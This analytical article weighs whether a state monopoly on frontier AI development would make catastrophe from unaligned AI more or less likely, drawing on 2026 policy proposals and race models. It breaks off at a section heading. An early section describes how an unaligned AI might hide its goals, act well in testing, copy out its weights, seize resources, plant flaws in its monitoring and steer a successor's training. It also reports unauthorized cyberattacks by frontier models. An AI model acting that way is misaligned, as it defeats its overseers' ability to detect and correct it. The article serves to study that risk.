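# Government monopoly or private development: which carries more risk from unaligned AI?

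## What a government monopoly on AI research would be

A government monopoly on artificial intelligence (AI) research would allow only a state-directed project to lawfully develop the most capable AI models within the state's territory. No country has such a monopoly. In the United States, private companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta and xAI build the leading models, and in China private and quasi-private firms do. Until early 2026, it was mostly AI safety researchers and defence planners who considered whether a government might take over this work. Then a dispute between the Pentagon and Anthropic over military uses of Anthropic's models made it a public issue. The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* recounted this change that June.

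People want or fear nationalization for many reasons, including profits, jobs, military power and free speech. The narrower question for AI safety is whether a government monopoly would make a catastrophe from unaligned AI more or less likely than leaving the work to private companies. Nobody has tried such a monopoly with AI, so the evidence is indirect, and the answer depends a good deal on what "monopoly" and "unaligned" mean.

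### Unaligned AI

An unaligned AI is an AI system that pursues goals its makers did not intend. This can happen because developers train a model rather than writing its goals into its code. During training, they adjust a vast set of learned numbers (the model weights) until the model's behaviour scores well on the tasks and ratings they have chosen. A model that has learned a different goal from the intended one, such as pleasing whoever grades it, will also score well if both goals lead to the same behaviour during training.

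Usually the mismatch is minor and the developer retrains the model. It becomes catastrophic if the system is too capable for anyone to correct. Such a system would have a reason to conceal its goals, because the developer would change them if it knew. The system might behave well during testing, copy its weights to computers outside the developer's control, break into other systems to get money and computing power, and act openly only once people could no longer shut it down.

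Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal included a similar idea in S. 2938, the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025*, which they introduced in September 2025. Its definition of a "loss-of-control scenario" includes a system that "pursues goals that are different from those intended by human designers or operators". The bill separately covers "scheming behavior", which means deceiving its designers or operators, for example by hiding capabilities or trying to subvert a shutdown mechanism.

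All of this can happen without the developer releasing the model. Companies use their own models to write code and do research, and some of that work goes into the next model. A model doing this work may be able to reach its own weights, the software that monitors it and the computers used to train its successor. If it is unaligned, it could leave a flaw in the monitoring or steer the successor's training towards its own goals before any customer has used it. According to AP's *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026), frontier models have already carried out unauthorized cyberattacks, and advocates of regulation worry that the companies' systems do more and more of the work autonomously while their reasoning becomes harder to inspect.

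Rules that apply only at release therefore come too late for part of the danger. For example, S. 2938 would forbid a developer to "deploy" an advanced model without joining a federal testing programme, but it defines deployment as giving access to someone outside the developer's custody, so the ban does not cover purely internal use. A separate duty to take part in the programme would apply earlier, because the bill counts anyone who takes steps to begin a training run as a developer. A state project that never sold anything would face the same internal danger as a company.

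### What makes it a monopoly

Under a government monopoly on AI research, the state has the exclusive legal right to do the research, directs the work, and controls compute, the hardware and running time needed to train and run models.

Exclusivity means that the law forbids anyone but the government to develop frontier models, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 placed a comparable ban on the private production of fissile material. For AI, legislators need a line between forbidden and permitted work, and the obvious candidate is the amount of computation used in training. S. 2938 sets that line at 10²⁶ operations. A "monopoly on AI research" with this kind of threshold would cover only frontier models, leaving smaller models, most university research and nearly all applications in private hands.

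A fixed threshold also becomes less effective over time. As algorithms improve, developers need less computation to reach a given capability, so private groups could eventually build a model as capable as a past frontier model while staying under the threshold. The state would have to keep lowering the threshold, outlawing more and more ordinary computing, or accept that its monopoly covers only the newest systems. Hawley and Blumenthal seem to have seen this problem, at least for regulation, since their bill would have the Secretary of Energy propose rules that adapt to gains in algorithmic efficiency.

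Under state direction, public officials would decide which models to train, what tests a model must pass, when to stop and who may use the result. Who employs the researchers is secondary. The single organisation that did the work (the state project) might consist of civil servants or of a company's existing staff working under contract. A practical test of state direction is whose order prevails when officials and engineers disagree about whether to continue a training run.

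Control of compute makes the prohibition enforceable. A government can find and inspect large data centres more easily than it can detect a few researchers with a new idea. S. 2938 would require the Secretary to outline proposals for continuous, automated monitoring of AI hardware and cloud computing. Under a monopoly, the state would presumably go further and own, lease or ration the largest clusters.

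An arrangement that lacks any of these features is not a government monopoly. A state laboratory that competes with private ones is another developer. If the government gives one company an exclusive charter but does not direct its work, the result is a private monopoly protected by the state. A government that only rations chips can slow companies down but cannot tell them what to build.

### Degrees of state control

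Between today's companies and a state laboratory lie several intermediate arrangements.

| Arrangement | Owner | Who decides on training and release | Can rivals build frontier models? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lightly regulated companies | Private investors | The companies, under general law and voluntary promises | Yes |
| Licensed companies | Private investors | The companies, within conditions that a regulator can enforce by refusing permission | Yes, with a licence |
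| State equity stakes | Private investors and the state | Company boards, with state influence as far as its votes or vetoes reach | Yes |
| Soft nationalization | Private investors | Companies and officials, with officials gaining the last word on more questions | Yes, on the state's terms |
| Contractor-run state project | The state controls the project; contractors supply staff and facilities | Officials | No |
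| Fully state-run project | The state | Officials | No |

Only the last two are monopolies. The others are only roughly in order of government control, because a small passive shareholding gives a government less control than a strict licence does, and a government can use several at once.

Soft nationalization means growing state control over private AI companies through reporting, testing, procurement and access rules, without a change of owner. The reasoning behind the term is that a government worried about national security wants particular kinds of control: advance sight of new models, a say over who may use them, protection of the weights against theft, and priority for its own agencies. It can obtain each of these by a separate measure and add more as its worries grow. Ownership would bring little more and would cause great legal and political difficulty, so on this view a government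 would turn to it last.

The Cairo Review described a similar escalation for the United States. It begins with visibility (mandatory reports, model evaluations, disclosure of large computing clusters) and moves on to conditional permission, under which the government has a say over certain deployments. The next stage is operational integration, with classified development work and state allocation of computing capacity. Seizure becomes a serious option only if these measures fail, or after a crisis. By mid-2026 the country had moved some way in this direction. A June executive order invited developers to voluntarily give the government access to new models 30 days before release, and rejected a licensing regime. The Cairo Review concluded that soft nationalization was "already underway" and formal nationalization was not close.

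The escalation might not stop short of a takeover. Obstacles such as the cost of compensation, constitutional questions and the size of the parent companies matter a great deal while officials regard AI as an important industry. They would matter much less to a government that believed superintelligence was imminent and might escape control. Such a government might well find the money and the legal authority, or impose so many conditions on the companies that their private ownership meant little. The disagreement is largely about how alarmed officials will become, and how quickly.

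### Why equity stakes are not enough

Most of the public discussion in 2026 was about government ownership of shares in AI companies. In June, Senator Bernie Sanders introduced the American AI Sovereign Wealth Fund Act, which would levy a one-time 50% tax on the stock of large AI companies, payable in shares. Roll Call's *Sovereign wealth fund tax on AI companies unveiled by Sanders* (2026) put the threshold at $200 million in annual sales and reported that the fund could neither sell the shares nor bail out the companies. A seven-member commission would vote the shares. According to the Office of Sen. Bernie Sanders' *Sanders Introduces Legislation to Create $7 Trillion AI Sovereign Wealth Fund*, the president would nominate its members from a list provided by Congress, and the commission could block company decisions it judged harmful. Roll Call thought the bill unlikely to pass a Republican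 Congress.

President Donald Trump's version is vaguer. In June, Dlouhy, Hordern and Ghaffary's *Trump signals interest in US govt holding stakes in leading AI companies* quoted him on making the public "a partner with the companies", and traced the idea to a proposal OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, made to the administration in early 2025. By July, Altman was suggesting a 5% government stake in each leading developer, which would need Congress's approval, according to a Financial Times report cited in Engadget's *OpenAI reportedly wants all AI companies to give the US government*.

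Neither plan would create a monopoly, because the state could own 5% of five rival companies and they would still be rivals. Small stakes also give the government little authority. CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic* noted that the government received no board seat with its stake of about 9.9% in the chipmaker Intel. A "golden share", which gives its holder a veto over certain decisions, is stronger, but officials can use the veto for whatever purpose they choose. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute, a think tank that favours free markets, pointed out in June 2026 that the Trump administration had used its golden share in U.S. Steel to keep an unprofitable plant in Illinois open.

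Sanders's plan comes closest to real control, because one commission holding half the votes in every large developer could try to slow them all at once, which no company can do by itself. However, with only half the votes, the commission could block a shareholder resolution but not pass one alone. A new laboratory with a lot of compute and few sales would also fall below the tax threshold.

Owning shares in an AI company may even weaken the oversight a government already exercises. Kalash (2026) argued in *Is the Age of Purely Private-Sector AI Coming to an End?* that a state with such shares may become less willing to investigate the company or hold it liable for harm. He proposed a separate public fund with capped or suspended voting rights and no special power over what the models produce. This would resolve much of the conflict of interest, but it would also remove most of the power that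 could make state ownership relevant to unaligned AI.

### A national monopoly is not a world monopoly

An American monopoly would bind developers on American territory, but Chinese laboratories would carry on. The security technologist Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders judged that China's open models might trail the leading American ones by only a few months, according to InternetUA's *Якщо “бульбашка” ШІ лусне* (2026), a Ukrainian summary of their article in The Guardian. Many of these models are open-weight, meaning that the developer publishes the weights for anyone to download, and no later law can recall the downloaded copies.

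China has no monopoly either. Its government can steer private laboratories through procurement, model registration, the allocation of compute and direct instructions, so it has less need to seize them, The Cairo Review argued. A takeover might also drive away the researchers and commercial energy the laboratories depend on. The Chinese state has more control over AI development than the American one does, but many developers still compete in China.

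A monopoly in one country could also affect others. The same article warned that Washington and Beijing each tend to read the other's soft controls as a sign of militarization. Beijing would find it much harder to see an official American AI project as anything else. Limiting frontier development to one project worldwide would require an agreement between at least these two governments and a way to verify that both complied.

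### Where the idea stands in December 2026

The most direct reference to nationalization in an American bill is a single clause of S. 2938. The bill would place a testing programme in the Department of Energy and require it to develop options for "governmental oversight, including potential nationalization or other strategic measures", in case artificial superintelligence seems likely to arise. It defines superintelligence as AI that can work autonomously for long periods, match or exceed people in most domains, and potentially modify itself in ways that could plausibly circumvent human control. The clause calls only for options, and the bill went to the Senate commerce committee the day it was introduced. The Cairo Review found the same wording in a draft bill by Senator Marsha Blackburn and took it as an early sign of contingency planning.

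President Trump ruled out nationalizing the leading AI laboratories in an interview with TIME, but answered "I might" when asked about taking shares (Stan, 2026, *Trump says the US might take a stake in OpenAI and Anthropic*). His administration has acquired stakes in 41 companies, by the Cato Institute's count, and was considering one in the chip designer Nvidia at the start of December, according to CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses*.

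Some writers outside government go much further and propose nationalizing AI companies. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman called AI a weapon of mass destruction that its present owners should not hold. In *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), he proposed taking the companies without compensating their owners, using the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that gives the president powers over industry. Schneier and Nathan Sanders proposed that the United States consider nationalizing OpenAI and Anthropic if they prove financially unviable in the market. Futurism's *Insiders Afraid the Government Will Nationalize the AI Industry* reported in March that Altman, speaking of artificial general intelligence (AGI), had said "it might be better if building AGI were a government project", though he thought this unlikely on the current trajectory.

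Thierer opposes nationalization in every form, including equity stakes. He expects it to stifle competition, reward firms for pleasing politicians, weaken the United States against foreign rivals and give officials power over what people can read and say. The legal scholar Ilya Somin (2026) argued in *Bernie Sanders' Dangerous and Unconstitutional Plan to Expropriate AI Firms* that taking half of the companies' stock would violate the Takings Clause of the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay just compensation for private property it takes.

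Thierer's worry about speech is part of a wider concern about power concentration, in which so few people or institutions control AI capabilities that others can no longer check them. This danger is serious but different from unaligned AI, because a state project could produce a perfectly obedient AI and still lead to tyranny. Much of the rest of the debate is about who should profit. S. 2938 is unusual in directly connecting nationalization to AI that might escape human control.

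### How ownership could change the risk

Ownership does not directly affect what a model learns in training. A monopoly can change the risk from unaligned AI only by changing the circumstances in which people build and supervise the models. It could do this in four main ways.

The most obvious change under a government monopoly would be the number of developers racing each other. When several laboratories compete, each is under pressure to cut safety work so that a rival does not get there first, a pressure known as race dynamics. A monopoly would end the domestic race but leave the race with foreign developers in place, and might intensify it.

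A government monopoly would also change the motives of the people making decisions. Officials don't need revenue and investors as company executives do, but they have to think about elections, superiors and military rivals. Their motives would probably also depend on why the state took over. The Cairo Review listed a Chinese breakthrough and military dependence on frontier models among the triggers for nationalization, and a government that acted for either reason would probably want more capable systems sooner. Officials are also not necessarily more cautious than executives. AP described Trump in December 2026 as hostile to anything that might hinder the industry and as having encouraged it to police itself.

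The third route is outside checks. Regulators, courts, journalists and independent safety organisations (such as METR and Apollo Research, which test models or study how to make them safe) can catch mistakes that a developer misses or ignores. A state project could give inspectors access that companies refuse. It could also classify everything, legally limiting information to people with a government clearance and leaving the state to supervise itself.

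Finally, a monopoly would affect the risk through competence, because somebody has to recruit researchers who understand alignment, protect the weights from foreign spies, and notice warning signs in time to act on them. A state might be better at security than private developers but worse at hiring. The effects also depend on one another. Any time a monopoly gained by ending the domestic race would reduce the risk only if those in charge used it for safety work and had people able to do that work.

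A government monopoly should be compared with regulated private development, not just with the current system. American companies now work under light rules, and the accord that their leaders signed with Trump in September 2026 is voluntary. A monopoly might look good beside this simply because it brought compulsory testing, security standards and an authority able to stop a training run, but a licensing regime could bring all of those while leaving the companies private. Some proposals for regulation are stricter than a monopoly in one respect, because they would halt or ban work that a state project would exist to continue. TechRadar's *Bernie Sanders claims AI is an 'unprecedented threat' and 'national emergency'* described a plan for a federal Department of Artificial Intelligence, which Sanders intends to revive in January 2027. Companies would have to suspend work on advanced models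 until the department set safety requirements, and the law would permanently ban superintelligence.

A fair comparison sets a government monopoly against both regulated and unregulated private development. Unlike good regulation of private companies, a monopoly removes domestic rivals and puts officials in charge of the work itself. The drawback is that the same government then both develops the AI and oversees its development.

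## Race models: how the number of developers affects risk

If one state project replaced several competing companies, fewer developers would be racing to build advanced AI. Economists and philosophers have studied how this affects risk using race models, simplified mathematical games in which competing developers each trade speed against safety. Most later work cites the model in *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013). In that model, risk usually falls when there are fewer developers, but it rises when the developers are more hostile to each other. A government monopoly could change both the number of developers and how hostile they are.

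### How the model works

Suppose that n teams compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, which is equally likely to fall anywhere from 0 to μ. It also chooses a level of safety, s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (total safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the team with the highest score builds the AI. That AI works as intended with probability s, where s is the winning team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

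The parameter μ measures how much a team's capability matters compared with cutting corners on safety. At μ = 1, a team that drops all its precautions gains as much as the gap between the least and most capable teams possible. At μ = 10, it gains only a tenth of that gap, so teams have much less reason to drop precautions.

A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the other teams. With e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and with e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster. Armstrong and colleagues left out enmities above 1, which would describe teams that prefer a disaster to a rival's victory.

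They then looked for the Nash equilibrium, a set of safety levels at which no team can gain by changing only its own. This equilibrium depends on what the teams know.

In the simplest case, no team knows how capable any team is, including itself. This is plausible because a developer may know its staff and computers well and still have little idea how hard the remaining problems are. All the teams then face the same decision and choose the same s, and each wins with probability 1/n.

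Now let one team lower its safety by a tiny amount, ε. Its chance of winning rises by ε/μ. Taking a win from a rival is worth se to the team, because the AI works with probability s and owning a working AI is worth e more than watching a rival own it. The expected gain is therefore εse/μ. However, the team would have won anyway with probability 1/n, and in those cases it has added ε to the chance of disaster, which costs it ε/n. In equilibrium the gain and the cost are equal:

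se/μ = 1/n, so s = μ/(en).

The risk of disaster is 1 − μ/(en) when μ is below en. When μ is at least en, teams gain nothing by cutting corners, so they all choose total safety and the risk is 0.

In this result, the number of teams and the enmity between them affect risk only through their product. Halving the number of teams reduces risk exactly as much as halving the enmity, and a policy that halved one and doubled the other would leave the risk unchanged.

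If each team knows its own capability, x, but not its rivals', it chooses s = x/(en − e + 1), up to the maximum of 1. Weak teams take the biggest risks because they have little hope of winning otherwise. The most capable team still wins, so the risk is high only if all the teams are weak. The overall risk is 1 − nμ/((n + 1)(en − e + 1)) when μ is below en − e + 1, and (en − e + 1)ⁿ/((n + 1)μⁿ) otherwise.

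When all teams know each other's capabilities, only the leader's margin over the runner-up, Δ, matters. The leader sets s = Δ/e, again up to 1, which is the most caution it can take before the runner-up finds it worthwhile to compete. The leader can therefore be perfectly safe if it is far ahead, but takes almost no precautions in a close race. Averaged over all possible margins, the risk is 1 − μ/(e(n + 1)) when μ is below e. For larger μ, the risk also includes the term (μ − e)ⁿ⁺¹/(e(n + 1)μⁿ).

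### Five companies or two states

To see what this implies for a monopoly, set μ = 1 and compare five companies that are moderately hostile to each other (e = 0.5) with two state projects, say an American and a Chinese one, that each regard the other's victory as no better than a disaster (e = 1). The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues then give these risks:

| Developers | Enmity | Nobody knows any capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
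|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five companies | 0.5 | 60% | 72.2% | 67.2% |
| Two hostile state projects | 1 | 50% | 66.7% | 66.7% |
| Three hostile state projects | 1 | 66.7% | 75% | 75% |

Replacing the five companies with two states lowers the risk by ten percentage points if no team knows any team's capability, including its own, but by only half a point if every team knows all the teams' capabilities. Adding a third hostile state raises the risk above its level with the five companies, whatever the teams know.

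The enmity of 0.5 between companies is a guess, and the comparison is sensitive to it. In the no-information case, five companies with an enmity of 0.4 are as dangerous as the two hostile states. At 0.3 the companies' risk is 33%, and nationalizing them would make a disaster more likely. Two state projects with an enmity of 0.5 would have no risk without information and a 41.7% risk with full information. A government monopoly reduces the number of developers but may increase the enmity between them, and its effect on risk depends on the size of each change.

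There is reason to expect e to rise. A company that loses the race loses money and market share, whereas a government may fear for its country's independence. How much it fears this depends on what it thinks the winner would get. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) sets out the usual case for racing as a prisoner's dilemma between two states. Each gets 4 if it races alone, 3 if neither races, 2 if both do and 0 if only the other races. Each state therefore does better by racing, whatever the other does, although both would do better if neither raced than if both did.

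They argued that this picture depends on the doubtful assumptions that the winner could dominate everyone else and that the rival is bound to race. If they are right, enmity between states should be well below 1. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) supports a similar conclusion with a model in which two states each choose to race or pause. If the cost of uncontrolled superintelligence exceeds the benefit of winning, self-interest can favour a moratorium. But whether states race depends on what their governments believe about the rival, the benefit of winning and the cost of losing control.

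The comparison also makes the monopoly look safer than it should, because it assumes that only two developers would remain, when China's laboratories would still be separate from one another. With four developers and an enmity of 1, the no-information risk is 75%. The model cannot properly describe that situation, however, because it gives every pair of teams the same enmity, and the Chinese laboratories would presumably mind losing to each other less than losing to the US government.

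### What secrecy does

State secrecy seems to reduce risk in this model. Armstrong and colleagues found that risk is lowest when nobody knows anything about capabilities. Companies constantly advertise theirs, whereas a state project could classify them.

But a classified project still knows its own capability and hides it only from rivals, so classification moves the race from the last column of the table to the one before it. That change makes no difference to the risk for the hostile states, and it raises the risk for the five companies from 67.2% to 72.2%. Secrecy does lower the risk when skill counts for more. For two hostile projects at μ = 4, the risk is 22.9% if both know everything and 8.3% if each knows only its own capability. Dividing the work among more teams can then lower the risk if they keep their capabilities secret, because the winner is less likely to be a weak team. Nobody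 has measured μ for frontier AI, so the model cannot show whether a secret project would be safer.

Armstrong and colleagues cautioned that secrecy can interfere with building trust, which makes it harder for teams to reach an agreement. Their model cannot represent this effect, because each team chooses its safety level once and the race then ends, so information can affect only how hard a team competes.

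*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) models two firms that can react to each other by speeding up, slowing down or pausing at any moment, while safety knowledge improves at a steady rate. A disaster that would end both firms' profits becomes possible once the more advanced firm gets ahead of that knowledge. The firms race if the danger is low, but if it is high enough, each can be willing to hold back as long as the other does, without a government forcing them to.

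For example, suppose that both firms' profits grow by 10% a year when both race, and that safety knowledge advances at half the maximum speed of development. If the danger from racing is equivalent to a constant hazard of more than 5% a year, both firms do better by developing only as fast as safety knowledge advances than by racing forever. They may still race, because over a middle range of danger each will race if it expects the other to.

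Secrecy makes restraint harder to sustain in this model. When a firm's internal progress stays hidden for a while, it can build a longer lead before its rival notices and responds, so it gains more by cheating. Fudenberg and Koh thought their results might also apply to competition between the United States and China. A classified project would presumably lengthen the delay before the other side could respond. Since frontier development goes on for years and governments watch each other, this model seems to treat secrecy more realistically than one with a single choice made in ignorance.

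### Why a lone developer looks safe

The formulas of Armstrong and colleagues do not apply to a lone developer, so they cannot be used to calculate the risk of a worldwide monopoly. Their derivation balances the danger of cutting corners against the benefit of beating a rival, and a lone developer has no rival. Setting n = 1 therefore gives nonsensical results. With μ = 1 and e = 1, a lone team's risk is 0 under the no-information formula and 50% under the private-information formula.

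Under the model's assumptions, a lone team wins whatever its score, so it chooses total safety and never causes a disaster. This is not evidence that a real monopoly would be safe, because the model assumes that any team can have total safety by accepting a lower score and that rivalry is the only reason to choose less safety. A real state project might not know how to make its AI safe, might hurry for political reasons, or might mistake a dangerous system for a safe one.

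More recent work includes danger that does not come from rivalry. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models laboratories in the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. Each laboratory divides its compute between serving customers, safety research and research that makes its AI more capable. Every month that a powerful system is in use carries some danger, and each step to a stronger and less familiar system adds more. Safety knowledge builds up and reduces both dangers.

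In the main scenario, three competing laboratories take 18 months to get through this period, and the probability of catastrophe is 75%. The probability is 53% with two laboratories and 81% with four or five. If a rule holds all three laboratories to the same, much lower level of capability research, the period lengthens to 69 months and the probability falls to 6%.

A laboratory keeps delaying until one more month would reduce the total hazard by less than Nr + κ(N − 1)π, where N is the number of laboratories, r is the monthly discount rate, κ is the effect of a head start on the odds of winning, and π is the share of the industry's value that goes to the winner. For three laboratories in the main scenario, this threshold is 8.3% a month. Each laboratory will refuse a delay that would make everyone a good deal safer, because it bears only a third of the danger that its own speed creates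 and might lose the winner's share by waiting.

With N = 1 the expression equals r, or 0.25% a month, which is also the condition for the common rule. A lone developer that cared only about its own long-run value would therefore create a risk of about 6%. That figure is more sensible than zero, but only within the scenario, which starts from an assumed 75% taken from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. When Gan started from 25% instead, the common rule gave 3.8%.

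A monopoly in one country could not take 69 months if foreign developers were close behind. Gan also worked out the best common rule that delays the finish by at most 12 months, which gave a 47% probability of catastrophe. Although the model has no foreign rivals, this figure is probably a better guide to what a national monopoly could achieve with a short lead. It is much lower than 75%, but most of the benefit of going slowly is lost.

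### More developers, more chances of a mistake

The number of developers could matter even if none of them was racing. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, considered groups whose members all want the common good and can each take a step that affects everybody. Their judgements differ, and the step goes ahead if even one of them thinks it worthwhile. One of the paper's examples is Thomas Austin, a grazier who had a dozen or two rabbits brought to Australia in 1859. Many other people could have done the same but had not.

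If N developers judge independently, and each has a probability p of mistaking a harmful step for a good one, the probability that at least one of them takes it is 1 − (1 − p)ᴺ. If five developers each have a 5% chance of making a fatal error, such as deploying an unaligned AI because its tests looked fine, the chance that at least one makes one is 1 − 0.95⁵, or 22.6%. For ten developers it is 40.1%.

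These figures assume that the developers' errors are independent, which they probably are not. AI developers hire each other's staff, read the same research and train their models in similar ways. If exactly the same flaw would fool all five, the chance of a fatal error is 5%, the same as for one developer. The true chance is likely to be in between. For example, if there is a 3% chance of a flaw that fools everybody and the rest of each developer's 5% is independent, the total is 12.6%.

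*AI Safety and Competition* (Choi, Jeon and Menicucci, 2026) found that companies are more likely to deploy AI too early when their technologies are more closely correlated. It also found that competition can delay deployment, since a company may wait to learn from its rivals' experiments for free.

The calculation favours a monopoly because it assumes that the lone project has the same 5% chance of error as each company. A project that silenced its critics could easily have a higher chance of error, and above 22.6% it would be more dangerous than the five independent companies together. Bostrom and colleagues made a similar point with a deliberately silly rule that lets only the tallest member of a group act. The rule removes the bias towards action but leaves the group exposed to the tallest member's mistakes.

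In the calculations, a majority vote among those able to act did better, coming close to the result they would get with perfect knowledge. Private developers could get much of this benefit if a shared body had to approve each dangerous step. Giving every member a veto would be too cautious, because a single pessimist could then block something good.

A national law or monopoly also does not solve the problem between countries. Bostrom and colleagues observed of national laws that the country with the most favourable opinion of a step is the most likely to allow it.

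### When fear of a shared disaster does not help

One might expect a large enough danger to make any racer careful. Tan (2026), in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk*, argued that it need not. In this model, which first appeared in December 2025, two states are close to deploying an AI that will be worth V. Deploying it costs I. The AI is aligned with probability π, and if it is not, each side suffers a loss of D. The one that deploys first gets most of the value, leaving a share S for the other. Their expected payoffs are:

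Leader: (1 − S)πV − (1 − π)D − I

Follower: SπV − (1 − π)D

The expected loss from catastrophe, (1 − π)D, is the same for the leader and the follower, so it cancels out when a state compares the two payoffs. The state therefore deploys as soon as V exceeds I/((1 − 2S)π), however large D is. But the leader's payoff is only above zero at a much higher V. Tan called the range between these two values of V the "suicide region", because a state there rationally deploys an AI from which it expects to lose.

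Suppose, for illustration, that I is 1, D is 100, π is 90% and the follower gets nothing. Each state will deploy once the AI is worth 1.1, although it expects a loss at any value below 12.2. If we count the damage to both states, nobody should deploy until the AI is worth 23.3. If D were 1,000, the states would still deploy at 1.1, so a limited accident that led everyone to fear a larger D would not slow the race unless governments reacted by changing the payoffs.

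The risk grows when a developer believes its AI is safer than its rival's. If a state thinks its AI has a 90% chance of being aligned and its rival's only 85%, deploying first seems to save it an expected loss of 5. That is more than the whole cost of deployment, so the state would deploy even if its AI were worth nothing. Companies can reason the same way, but a state project with a military adversary might find it especially easy to do so.

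One of the two remedies Tan examined is private liability, under which a developer would deposit money before deployment and forfeit it by deploying without an independent safety certificate. When the winner takes everything, the liability must be 2D, the combined loss of both sides, to close the suicide region completely. Tan conceded that no company or government could deposit a sum equal to the loss from human extinction, but smaller deposits would still discourage unsafe deployment to some extent.

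Prize-sharing would give the loser part of the benefits, for instance through a treaty. The share needed is (1 − π)D/(I + 2(1 − π)D), or 47.6% with the numbers above. It approaches one half as the possible catastrophe grows.

Liability suits companies better than states, because a government can demand a deposit from a company but nobody can demand one from the government's own project. Sharing the prize might also be easier within a country than between two governments that each fear domination. Within a country, customers can buy from several companies and the state can tax the winner.

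The size of the catastrophe cancels out only on the assumption that if one state waits, its rival will deploy an equally dangerous AI. If waiting sometimes meant that nobody deployed, the size would matter. Tan cited a RAND model by Abraham, Kavner and Moon in which cooperation is stable if the harm from misalignment exceeds the advantage of being first. Tan attributed the difference to timing, since the RAND model describes the choice before a race begins and the suicide region describes the last stage of the race. Fudenberg and Koh's result that a high enough danger rules out perpetual racing fits this explanation.

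Tan expected the cancellation to hold for any number of rivals, so reducing six developers to two would not remove it. It disappears only when the last two rivals come under a single decision-maker, who then counts the damage to both, and a national monopoly cannot bring them together in this way.

### A public competitor or a common rule

None of these models includes a state that bans private development and develops AI itself. The nearest has a public developer that competes with private ones. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, Bueno de Mesquita, Dziuda and Polborn (2026) modelled firms that divide limited resources between speed and safety. As the number of firms grows, more of the industry's resources go into speed and the risk rises. Above a critical number, the firms race even though they expect to be worse off if anyone succeeds. A firm that stayed out would still suffer from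 a catastrophe caused by a rival, so each may as well try to win.

Two of the policies they considered, merging firms and adding a cautious public developer, reduce the harm under some conditions. The University of Chicago's Harris School of Public Policy (2026), where two of the researchers work, described the second as a government-sponsored project that puts safety before speed and so leads its private competitors to be more careful too. This supports a state laboratory but not a monopoly, since part of the benefit comes from how private firms respond. It also requires the state laboratory to be cautious, because one meant to beat China would be another competitor in the race.

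Gan found that a single cautious developer has less influence than a common rule. When one of three laboratories almost stops its capability research, the other two reduce theirs only from 50% to 35% of their compute. The probability of catastrophe falls from 75% to 57%, about a quarter of the reduction a common rule would achieve. The other laboratories may even speed up. In a close race between N laboratories, they follow a small slowdown only if the winner's prize is more than N(N − 2) times what each laboratory would keep without winning. The prize must therefore be more than three times as large with three laboratories, and more than fifteen times with five.

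A speed limit shared by all three laboratories, by contrast, lowers the probability to 6% while they remain private. In this model, a regulator that can limit every developer's speed could therefore provide most of the benefit that a monopoly seems to offer. Requiring every laboratory to raise its safety research from 5% to 25% of its compute lowers the probability only to 53.6%, because the laboratories respond by moving compute from customers into faster capability research. Adding a speed limit to this requirement lowers the probability to 4.1%. Gan concluded that the September 2026 accord between the White House and the AI companies would not slow the race, because it provides for audits but does not limit speed.

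A common rule is hard to enforce because a laboratory that secretly breaks it improves its chances of winning. The regulator therefore needs a reliable way to check what laboratories are using their compute for. A government with a monopoly would have no legal domestic competitors to police, but it would still have to detect illegal ones.

Rationing compute is a less reliable way to reduce risk. Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues found that giving each firm more resources always brings AGI sooner, but that the effect on risk reverses at the critical number of firms. When there are few firms, they can use extra resources for more safety work as well as more speed. Limits on compute might therefore reduce risk when there are many firms and increase it when there are few.

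### What the models leave out

In all these models, a developer is a single decision-maker that understands its own interests. But a state project would consist of politicians, officials, contractors and researchers who might disagree about its goals. States and companies are also equally competent in the models, though a difference in competence could easily outweigh the effect of having fewer developers.

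Most of these models also treat safety as something a developer can obtain by spending enough time or money. This leaves out the main argument for having several laboratories, which is that nobody yet knows which alignment methods will work. Several laboratories can try different methods, and if one finds a good method, or clear evidence that the usual methods fail, it can help the others by publishing the result. The models count each additional developer as a source of danger but mostly omit this benefit, so they are biased towards concentration.

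Gan came closest to including it, with an ideal form of open source in which every laboratory publishes its capability research at once. No laboratory can then get ahead, each one takes account of all the danger its work adds, and the industry slows to the same pace as under the common rule. But the findings would also reach foreign rivals, which the model does not include.

The state does not fully control the number of developers either, because model weights can be stolen, a possibility that none of these race models includes. A spy who steals a frontier model's weights creates a new developer, or at least a new user, without paying for the training. A lone state project would be one target instead of five, but a single theft from it could end the monopoly.

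There is little experimental evidence about how people behave in such races. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reported that being behind leads to unsafe choices, which agrees with the 2013 model's prediction for teams that know only their own capability. However, the race was short and stylised, the danger fell only on the individual racer, and the main findings came from exploratory analyses that the researchers had not preregistered. An experiment in which a disaster hurt everyone would better test whether shared danger makes racers more careful, a point on which Tan's results differ sharply from Fudenberg and Koh's.

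## Arguments for one state project and for several private ones

In the race models, developers are interchangeable. A real monopoly would turn some companies into contractors, close others and leave foreign laboratories untouched. Whether that would make unaligned AI less likely depends on who would still build frontier models and how rival governments would react.

### Who would still build frontier models

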